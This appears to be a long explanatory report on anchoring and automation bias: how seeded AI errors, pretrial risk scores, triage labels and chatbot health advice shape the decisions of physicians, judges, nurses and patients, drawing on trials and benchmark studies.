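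*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found a large overall anchoring effect, even after allowing for unpublished studies. The effect was weaker or absent when the number was random or when participants had an incentive to be accurate. The wheel experiment is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in an office, where the early number usually carries some information and the caseworker may have little personal stake in accuracy.

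Researchers can avoid waiting for rare wrong outputs by *seeding errors*, or planting known mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that did this with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, calls these errors hallucinations, the usual term for false statements that a language model produces.

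Physicians with unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician.

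The 14-point difference is an average over sound and flawed recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on each flawed case was about 28 points. Even that figure doesn't measure the pull of a wrong output as defined above, because the trial had no group without advice, and part of the gap may be the benefit that the control group got from good recommendations. The same problem affects a study of 27 radiologists described in *Augmentation or erosion*. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system's suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong; for inexperienced readers the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The study shows that wrong suggestions are dangerous, but an office couldn't calculate a break-even from it.

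*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice improved accuracy, and wrong advice reduced it to well below that baseline.

Seeding tests also tend to include far more errors than staff would normally meet. Half the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions to the radiologists. People who notice so many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work. A test with one error in twenty would be more realistic but would need more cases.

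Seeding errors is riskiest on live cases, because a planted error can become a real escape. Even if the software holds each case until someone removes the error, the removal may fail, as the first attempt to correct the false diabetes diagnosis in London did. Closed or invented cases are safer, and an office can mix them into the normal queue as long as it blocks any resulting letter or payment. The office should tell staff beforehand that test cases will appear, without saying which ones, and explain the results afterwards. The results should describe teams, not rank individuals. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* warns against relying on individual scores.

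### Whether a later correction removes the effect

An office might hope to repair the damage by sending the caseworker a correction. In academic peer review, reviewers similarly score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then change their scores. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, tested whether reviewers stay too close to their first score. They recruited 108 researchers to review an invented paper whose main result was an animated graph. One group saw the working animation. The other saw only a frozen first frame, which made the result look much weaker, and scored the paper on that basis. The experimenter then blamed a technical fault, so that these reviewers had no reason to penalise the authors. They were asked to reload the page and invited to revise their scores.

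Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring. The group with the frozen graph rated the quality of the paper's evidence at an average of 1.9 out of 4 at first and 2.4 after the correction, the same as the group that had seen the working graph all along. The first group's overall score, on a ten-point scale, rose from 5.5 to 5.9, compared with 6.0 in the other group.

The result on the evidence score is encouraging, but the result on the overall score is inconclusive. Liu and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer from the group with the working graph gave a higher overall score than one from the other group, where 0.5 means no difference. The chance was 0.59 before the correction and 0.50 afterwards, with a confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.61, so the data are compatible with complete correction and also with none. Scores varied more than the researchers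 had expected when they chose the sample size.

Someone also explicitly told the reviewers that the graph had been faulty and asked them to look again, whereas Adler's caseworker gets no such message. The reviewers were revising their own judgment of a paper they had just read, which may be easier than departing from a machine's figure. The trial supports sending explicit corrections when an office finds a faulty summary, but it can't show that caseworkers would recover from an error nobody has pointed out.

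### When following advice is not anchoring

A measured pull doesn't prove that a reviewer has made a mistake. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Jason Collins (2025) objects that researchers apply the word anchoring to behaviour that may be sensible. His main example is a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI model was 85% accurate and chose training examples that supported this. The model was 66.5% accurate on the test data, and the researchers lowered this to 58% by reversing eight of its predictions. Workers with more time disagreed with the reversed predictions more often, which the researchers took as a sign that time reduces anchoring.

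Collins argues that someone with good reason to think a source is right 85% of the time should usually follow it. On this view the advice is a *prior*, a starting belief that a person revises with evidence. The workers' prior was wrong because the researchers had misled them. In a second experiment, people with the AI did better than people without it when its prediction was right, and worse when it was wrong. Whatever made workers less likely to follow bad predictions also made them less likely to follow good ones.

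Collins thinks the more common problem is relying on AI too little, and cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Medical Economics reports a similar finding from 52 clinical studies. It also reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found that people tend to override algorithms even when they know the algorithms are more accurate.

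The objection also applies to the physicians in Pakistan. *Trust or Verify*, the trial's registered plan, treats a larger gap between the groups as stronger automation bias. But a gap would appear even if every physician relied on GPT-4o exactly as much as its normal accuracy warranted, because the researchers had made it much less accurate than normal. A wrong diagnosis would harm the patient just as much in either case, but the cause affects the remedy. Physicians who rely sensibly on a source need better information about when it fails, and asking them to form a view first might reduce the benefit they get from it.

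Withholding and seeding can't separate justified reliance from anchoring, because both explanations predict that people will move towards whatever they see. The office can separate them by varying the output's reliability while keeping the figure the same. On closed cases, two groups of caseworkers would see the same $1,900. One group would learn, truthfully, that it came from a system with a typical error of $100, and the other that it came from a system with a typical error of $400. If the caseworkers' own typical error is $200, justified reliance predicts that the first group will give the figure a weight of about 0.8 and the second about 0.2. Similar weights in both groups would point to anchoring. A stricter version would use a number that everyone knows is random, which deserves no weight.

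The legal studies come close to this test. Bystranowski and colleagues describe experiments in which the sentences people gave moved towards a prosecutor's demand even though they knew it was random, which Collins's argument can't explain. In the studies with an unanchored group, irrelevant anchors had an effect of 0.52 and relevant ones 0.59. The difference would have been much larger if people had relied on the anchors sensibly. But that comparison is between different studies, and some of the "irrelevant" numbers, such as an award in an unrelated case, may have seemed informative.

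The evidence on AI advice is thinner. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the system's benchmark accuracy and a colour-coded reliability rating for each recommendation, based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which suggests that physicians can use reliability information when they have it. But the ratings also hinted at which recommendations were wrong, so the trial can't show how much the physicians without them anchored on the AI's advice.

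## Bail hearings: wrong inputs, risk scores and what judges do with them

In withholding tests with real defendants, bail judges in Wisconsin and Utah decided some cases, chosen at random, without the usual risk score. Bail is also well suited to tracing an error through several stages, because police and court staff enter the facts behind the score in a hurry, and the judge's decision affects the rest of the case.

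After an arrest, police take the person to jail and tell the staff which charges to book them on. Court or pretrial staff look up the person's criminal record and calculate a risk score, often within a day. Fixed rules turn the score into a recommendation. A judge then decides whether to release the person on a promise to return, require a deposit (cash bail) or keep them in jail. Later, a prosecutor decides which charges to pursue, and many cases end in a guilty plea.

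### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system developed with money from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. Dozens of US jurisdictions use it, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). The PSA uses the defendant's age and facts about their record and current charge, such as earlier convictions, missed court dates and whether the charge is violent. It does not use race or sex. The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new arrest for a violent crime.

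Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these results into a recommendation. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, describe the four steps that San Francisco used:

1. Staff calculate the two scores and the flag.
2. They check for charges that rule out release. If police have booked the person for a listed crime such as robbery, or for any violent crime when the flag is on, the recommendation is automatically "Release Not Recommended". The same applies to anyone extradited for the offence.
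3. For everyone else, a grid combines the two scores into one of four levels, from release with court reminders up to "Release Not Recommended".
4. A charge on a second list, such as arson, raises the level by one. So does the flag when the current charge is not violent.

Suppose a shoplifter scores 2 for missing court and 3 for a new arrest, with no flag. The grid gives the lowest level, release with court reminders. If the police book the case as robbery because the shoplifter pushed past a guard on the way out, the recommendation jumps to the highest level, although neither score changes.

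Arnold Ventures has since made these charge rules optional guidance and removed detention from the grid. San Francisco was still using the older version in 2020.

### Charges that did not hold up

Lum, Boudin and Price matched 1,916 assessments from 2016 and 2017 with court records. The assessments came from the city's public defender's office, where Boudin worked. The researchers recalculated each recommendation using only the charges that ended in a conviction. The courts had finished with 88% of the cases, and in 27% of those, charges that did not lead to a conviction had raised the recommendation. The automatic rule against release applied to 29% of cases under the booking charges and 9% under the conviction charges.

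Some of those booking charges may have been correct, because a jury may acquit someone who did commit the crime, or a prosecutor may drop a sound charge as part of a deal covering several cases. When Lum and colleagues left out people who had pleaded guilty only to charges from other cases, the figures were lower but the pattern was the same. They had no data on what judges did with the raised recommendations.

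An audit of final recommendations alone would also miss a racial difference. Charges that did not hold up triggered the automatic rule for 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others, yet they raised the recommendation about equally often in both groups. More of the Black defendants already had scores near the top of the grid, so the rule often did not change their recommendation. Judges can still see on the assessment sheet that the rule was triggered.

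Prosecutors can remove inflated charges, but they usually decide about 48 hours after booking, after the recommendation has been made. Waiting for their decision would keep everyone in jail longer. Lum and colleagues suggest having someone represent the defendant earlier, but they note that police have typically not written their report by then. An early checker might therefore have nothing to compare the charge with. A court could instead recalculate the score when the prosecutor files charges, and rehear the case if the recommendation becomes less restrictive. Lum and colleagues also suggest tracking how often police choose the more serious of two similar charges.

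### The staff who fill in the answers

Other inputs depend on the judgment of pretrial officers, who prepare reports for the judge. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people, mostly pretrial staff, including 48 people in Virginia. Virginia uses its own tool, which includes questions about employment and drug use. One officer counted 20 hours of work a week as employment, while a colleague in the same agency required 30. Another officer described changing answers for borderline defendants to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the new answer.

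A missing score can also count against a defendant. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and some pretrial staff suspected guards of falsely reporting that defendants had declined, to avoid arranging the interview. A public defender told Riley that courts hold a note about non-cooperation against the defendant.

Virginia's officers can formally override a recommendation if they give a written reason, but state guidelines limit overrides to 15% of cases. Some officers get around the limit by putting their views in comments to the court. One advised against release in rape cases for fear of blame, and preferred to leave any release decision to the judge. A judge who didn't know this might take the advice as an assessment of risk. Riley's interviews show how such distortions arise, but not how common they are or whether they increase detention overall.

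A wrong answer matters more when it is worth many points. According to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, the risk tool Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013 added 7 points if the defendant already had a case pending, and a total of 14 meant "high risk". If staff recorded a pending case by mistake, a defendant with 7 points would move from the lower part of the moderate range to high risk. A court with little time for checking could start with the answers worth the most points.

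### Two trials of the PSA

These errors affect bail only if judges use the score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. The judge released 705 of 943 people without cash bail when not given the printout, and 705 of 948 when given it.

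The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0), even though the result above looks like no effect. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found this by comparing each decision with the recommendation, using a slightly updated version of the same data.

The trial in Utah covered 9,855 people in four counties and counted only each person's first arrest. Judges there decided from electronic files, without a hearing. The table gives the share of people released without cash bail in each trial, calculated from the published counts and percentages.

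| Trial and recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, release recommended | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Dane County, cash bail recommended | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Dane County, all cases | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Utah, release recommended | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Utah, release not recommended | 14.7% | 15.6% |
| Utah, all cases | 18.3% | 23.6% |

In Dane County, a recommendation of cash bail made the judge about 8 percentage points more likely to require it, and a recommendation of release made release 3 or 4 points more likely. Only about a third of recommendations were for cash bail, so the two effects almost cancelled out. Utah's judges were far stricter than the PSA's recommendations. Seeing a recommendation of release made them about 8 points more likely to release, and other recommendations made little difference, so the overall release rate rose. An office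 that compares only overall approval rates with and without a tool could miss a real effect on individuals when opposing effects offset each other, as in Dane County.

The PSA did not make the Dane County judge more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted it as an error when the judge set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or released someone who then got into trouble. Courts see how people behave on release only if a judge releases them, but random assignment let the researchers estimate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the PSA, which was close to zero. Following the PSA in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly unnecessary cash bail. On that evidence, the judge had good reason to give the PSA limited weight. The researchers also found that replacing the judge with a large language model would have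 made decisions worse, but they published that result in October 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### A recommendation without a new score

Both trials gave judges a score and a recommendation together. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the two by studying a change in Kentucky law. Pretrial officers telephoned judges with the facts of a case and could tell them whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the law also recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the score was calculated.

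Albright compared the two groups before and after the change, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. After the law, that share rose by 15 percentage points, while decisions in high-risk cases hardly changed.

The recommendation may not explain all of that rise, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. With the other 20% accounted for, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. About 16% of defendants just above that line got lenient bail, so the increase amounts to 5 or 6 percentage points.

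Judges who already knew a defendant's risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright argues that it affected judges' decisions by reducing the blame they would face if someone they released reoffended, since they could point to the law. If so, judges were neither anchoring on the recommendation nor justifiably relying on it, and better information about the tool's accuracy might not change their behavior.

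The state also chose the cutoff for recommending lenient bail, which it set at 14 points. About 90% of cases scored below that, although judges had been granting lenient bail in only about a third of cases. A cutoff of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. A recommendation thus contains a policy choice as well as a prediction, and someone checking it needs to examine both.

Easier bail may not mean fewer people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms using risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Albright measured only the first bail decision. Some people can pay the bail a judge sets, and others stay in jail for reasons unrelated to bail.

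### When judges overrule the recommendation

A judge who departs from the recommendation might be correcting an error or introducing one. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this in a large mid-Atlantic city where cases were assigned to judges nearly at random. They compared the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among the people each judge released with the rate they would expect if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. They used the records of more lenient judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved.

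Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than random choice. In a survey, the more successful judges put more weight on mental health, substance use and financial resources, while the less successful put more on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

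This seems to conflict with Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA. Different methods of comparison may explain part of the conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested whether judges or the algorithm better identified risky defendants. A tool can do that well and still recommend cash bail too often. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, deciding without the PSA, set it in 25%.

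Judges also differ greatly in how often they follow a recommendation. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, RAND, 2024) found that when the recommendation was release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed it released over three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, with no difference in reoffending. If the two groups heard similar cases, the stricter judges were detaining many people without making the public safer.

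The final decision-maker's average performance is a poor guide to where to place checks. A court that relies on judges to catch errors in the score needs to know which judges catch them, and what information those judges have that the tool lacks.

### Why the Dane County trial found so little

Opposing effects explain much of the Dane County result. The contrast with Kentucky also looks larger than it is because Kentucky's effect is reported as a relative increase and Dane County's in points. Near Kentucky's cutoff, the 30–40% increase was only 5 or 6 points, similar to the 5.6-point rise in agreement in Dane County.

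The Dane County trial also involved only one judge. Given the range that Anwar and colleagues found, another judge might have followed the PSA far more often, or hardly at all. Defence lawyers and prosecutors sometimes described the defendant's circumstances at the hearing, so the judge had information besides the PSA. Utah's judges had no hearing, and Kentucky's decided by telephone within minutes. People with less independent information may rely more on a recommendation, but these places differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that.

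The trial's design may also have weakened the effect. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question the usual assumption that showing a judge a score in one case has no effect on the judge's decision in the next. A judge who sees the PSA in only half of all cases might ignore it to stay consistent. If a judge started using a score only after seeing it in more than 60% of cases, a trial that showed it in half would find no effect, while a full rollout could have a large one. Raji and Liu also model judges who respond less after seeing many high-risk results, or after learning that the tool has made mistakes.

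Their remedy is to give different judges scores in different shares of their cases. For now, the argument shows how a trial could mislead, but not that this one did. The Dane County judge responded to the PSA, and so did judges in Utah, where only about half of the defendants had a score in their file. Seeing the score only some of the time doesn't stop judges from using it, though they might use it more if they always had it.

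Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that risk-scoring tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The Utah trial, published three months later, is consistent with that conclusion. The other studies here use older data. Kentucky's cases date from 2011 to 2013, before the state switched to the PSA, and Dane County's trial began in 2017. All these tools add up points from a short list of facts, so the results may not apply to AI systems that write a persuasive summary of a case.

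### From a wrong charge to a guilty plea

Together, these results give a rough estimate of how often a wrong charge changes a bail decision. In Dane County, recommending cash bail instead of release would have raised the chance that the judge required it by about 12 percentage points, adding the effects of the two recommendations. Lum and colleagues found that charges that later failed raised the recommendation in 27% of San Francisco cases. If such charges had switched the recommendation from release to cash bail equally often in Dane County, about 3 in 100 defendants would have had to post cash bail because of them. The true figure could be lower, because many of the San Francisco increases only meant closer supervision, or higher, because judges see the booking charge and may react to it even without a score.

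For those defendants, the consequences can outlast the bail decision. McKay describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before trial. Someone can lose their job after even a few days in jail. People in this position face "heightened pressure to plead guilty, regardless of innocence", according to *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, an article by HRDAG, a group that analyses human rights data.

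Judges may detain the people with the strongest evidence against them, so comparing conviction rates for jailed and released defendants would not show that jail causes guilty pleas. Researchers can better estimate the effect of jail by comparing similar people whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient judges. Lum and colleagues cite five studies that found detention leads people to plead guilty to charges that would not otherwise have ended in conviction.

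An inflated charge can also affect the plea directly. Prosecutors often file the same charges that police booked, and plea negotiations start from those charges, so the defendant may get a worse offer.

If the defendant then pleads guilty to the inflated charge, an audit that relies on convictions will count the charge as correct. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their 27% too low. To find such errors, an auditor would have to compare the booking charge with the original evidence without knowing how the case ended.

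## Hospital triage: what the first label changes later

Researchers can check an early label more reliably in emergency medicine than in criminal cases, where convictions are a poor test of whether the booking charge was right. If a doctor misses a blood clot, it will often keep causing symptoms until someone finds it, so researchers can compare the first note about the patient with the later diagnosis.

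Triage is the stage at which a nurse decides how long each new arrival can safely wait. The nurse asks why the patient has come, measures vital signs such as heart rate, writes down a short reason for the visit and assigns an urgency level. Most US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, sets out the criteria, which are roughly these:

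- Level 1: the patient needs a doctor immediately, for example because they have no pulse.
- Level 2: the patient is at high risk, with signs such as new confusion, severe pain or unstable vital signs.
- Level 3: the patient is stable but will need two or more resources, such as blood tests and a scan.
- Level 4: the patient will need one resource.
- Level 5: the patient will need none.

Patients at the top two levels see someone within minutes, according to ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023). Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, while those at level 3 tend to wait longer.

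*Undertriage* means giving a patient a less urgent level than they need, and *overtriage* means giving a more urgent one. Undertriage delays that patient's care, while overtriage delays care for others by taking up staff and rooms. Nurses make both mistakes when they triage without AI. Zhang cites a study of more than five million US visits in which about a third of the patients who needed level 1 or 2 got the wrong level.

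### A true label that narrowed the search

The nurse's note may also influence what the doctor looks for. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 emergency visits to 104 VA facilities between 2011 and 2018 by patients with congestive heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that doctors treat differently.

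Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse, not an AI, entered a "patient visit reason". In 4.1% of visits the entry mentioned heart failure, for example "SOB/CHF". The other entries might say only "shortness of breath". Every patient in the study had heart failure, so the entries that mentioned it were accurate.

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
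| Average time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Had a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Lung clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Lung clot diagnosed within 30 days, including during the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

These figures compare visits to the same doctor and adjust for the patient's age, medical history, heart rate and other recorded differences.

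Ly and colleagues found no detectable difference after 30 days in how often labelled and other patients turned out to have clots, so a lower risk doesn't seem to explain why doctors tested the labelled patients less. The doctors seem to have anchored on the label. During the visit, they found about one in fifteen of the labelled group's clots, compared with about one in five of the other group's. Across the roughly 4,400 labelled visits, the differences amount to about 200 fewer patients tested and about seven fewer clots found that day.

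Labelled patients may have had a different risk of clots even though no difference was detected. The confidence interval is compatible with their having about a fifth fewer clots, which would justify some of the roughly one-third drop in testing. Using the 30-day figure also assumes that clots found later were already there during the visit. If some formed afterwards, perhaps during a hospital stay, the two groups could have had different risks on arrival but similar 30-day figures.

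Ly and colleagues could not exclude several other explanations. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" may tell the doctor the same thing, and the doctor may be responding to the patient instead of the note. In that case, removing the diagnosis from the screen would change little. The records also lacked some of the signs that doctors use, such as coughing up blood or swelling in both legs, and a nurse may have known that a patient often came in with worsening heart failure. But if this unrecorded information had correctly pointed away from a clot, the labelled patients should have had fewer clots. The 30-day result is therefore stronger evidence against this explanation than against the influence of the patient's own account.

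The study covers one pair of illnesses in patients who were almost all men, with an average age of 72. Ly and colleagues do not know whether the later diagnoses harmed anyone, and they think anchoring probably explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall.

A reviewer checking these notes for accuracy would have found nothing to correct, because the notes were true. Ly and colleagues suggest changing what the early stage passes on, so that doctors see the patient's signs and symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning which version of the note doctors see, since both are accurate and the diagnosis remains in the patient's history.

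### An AI tool that recommends the urgency level

R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues evaluated an AI triage tool at three emergency departments in the northeastern US, in a study published in NEJM AI. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), an economic analysis of the same rollout whose authors include staff of the tool's maker, explains how it works. The tool is not a language model. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing conditions and means of arrival to estimate the chances of three outcomes:

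1. death in hospital or admission to intensive care
2. emergency surgery
3. admission to hospital.

The tool recommends level 1 or 2 if the chance of either of the first two is high enough. For everyone else, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, and can choose a different level.

The researchers compared the 180 days before and after the tool arrived at each site, a total of 174,648 visits. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. Nurses also became better at recognising patients who would later die in hospital or need intensive care, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a reposted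 news article. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as seasonal changes in who comes in, but shifts this large suggest the recommendations changed nurses' decisions.

Nurses also recorded whether they agreed with each recommendation. Those who agreed often did generally better than the tool alone, and those who agreed rarely did worse than it. Taylor and colleagues caution that the first group may have been better nurses who knew when to agree. Agreement also doesn't show that a nurse followed the tool, since a nurse who would have chosen level 2 anyway agrees with a recommendation of level 2 without being influenced by it. To measure how often nurses followed the tool, a hospital would need a withholding test or a record of the level they chose before seeing the recommendation.

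A nurse's results can differ from the tool's only in cases where the nurse overrides it. In this comparison, overrides by nurses who usually agreed with the tool must therefore have improved on its triage levels overall, while overrides by nurses who rarely agreed made them worse. As with bail judges, a hospital needs to know which nurses' overrides help.

The study did not follow patients after they left the emergency department. Moving more people to the less urgent levels speeds up their care if they belong there, but the shorter stays can't show how many of them were sicker than they looked.

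### ChatGPT Health: advice with no nurse in between

People can also ask a chatbot how urgently they need care, and no professional sees the answer before they act on it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

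The study tested ChatGPT Health on 30 medical scenarios, each written with and without findings such as laboratory results. The scenarios also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. In each of its 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the right answers.

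In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it undertriaged the patient, advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It overtriaged the patient in 65% of responses about problems that could have been monitored at home, though it sent none of those patients to the emergency department. It was much more accurate for cases between these extremes, with 93% of responses correct when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 77% when they needed one within two days.

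The 52% comes from only two conditions. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for the other five. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling the two sets would lower the undertriage rate to 17%, though neither set is a representative sample of emergencies. One reviewer in the study's peer review file thought the combined results suggested better performance on emergencies than the researchers had first presented.

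Reassuring remarks from friends or family had a clear effect only in borderline cases, where the physicians considered either of two levels acceptable. The level changed in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with a remark, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one. Of those 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care. At least 11 of the 32 changes that followed a remark must have been towards more urgent care, so reassurance did not consistently make the advice less urgent. Thirty of the 32 stayed within the acceptable range.

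The supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' study reports that undertriage in the clear-cut urgent and emergency cases was slightly less common with a remark (13.4%) than without one (17.9%). The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the remarks caused the missed emergencies.

OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, Pulse reported. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined part of that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 basic descriptions to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the question and answer formats. The undertriage rates below are for the same four asthma and ketoacidosis descriptions as the 52% figure.

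| Question | Answer | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording, without the answer instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Two language models had converted the free-text answers into one of the four levels. Many answers gave conditional advice, such as checking blood sugar now, being seen today and going to the emergency department if the reading was high. The conversion reduced this to "within 24–48 hours". A hospital that turned a chatbot's advice into an urgency level would add a stage that could lose conditional advice in the same way.

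The models gave a new answer in each format, so the study can't separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. The physician who reviewed some of the answers also doubted that the asthma case had to be treated as an emergency. Still, conditional advice works only if the patient takes the reading and acts on it, and none of these tests included a patient.

### Newer models and the main complaint

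In other recent tests of language models, error rates vary widely with the illness and the task. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash undertriaged 8, and Grok 4.1 undertriaged 11. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, got 89% of answers right. Half of the urology cases needed immediate emergency care, so a model that always advised it would have scored 50%.

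*Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) used records from 228,104 real visits by children. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, read the notes on two children at a time and picked the more urgent case 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Average accuracy can hide errors at the most urgent level. The five models in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) came within one level of the right answer more than 82% of the time. But one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, gave level 1, the most urgent, to only 1.6% of patients when 16.8% needed it, and put most of the other patients who needed it at level 2. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was about twice as likely to undertriage women as men when its answer depended on the patient's gender.

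Most triage tests give the model a finished record, whereas a nurse learns the facts one at a time. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, by having them assign a triage level at five points during a conversation between a nurse and a patient. The study scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance agreement, and larger errors count more. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with complete records. They did worse with conversations, and improved little or not at all as they saw more of the conversation.

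In another test, the models could wait for more information before choosing a level. The best model scored 0.30 on 50 conversations, while three experienced clinicians scored about 0.9. The clinicians usually waited longer before deciding.

Srirag and colleagues deleted parts of the conversations to find out what the models were relying on. Removing the opening exchange, in which the patient states the main complaint, changed the scores at every later point, while removing later exchanges made almost no difference. The models could still identify warning signs in the later exchanges when asked to, but did not use them well in choosing a triage level.

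Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the complaint, but the complaint's position may not be the cause. When they moved it to the end of the conversation, the models' scores returned to normal once the models reached it. The models may give the complaint too much weight wherever it appears, in which case asking a model to read the rest of the conversation first might do little good. Language models wrote the 50 conversations in the comparison with clinicians, so the gap could be different with real patients.

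### Wrong labels and wrong places in the queue

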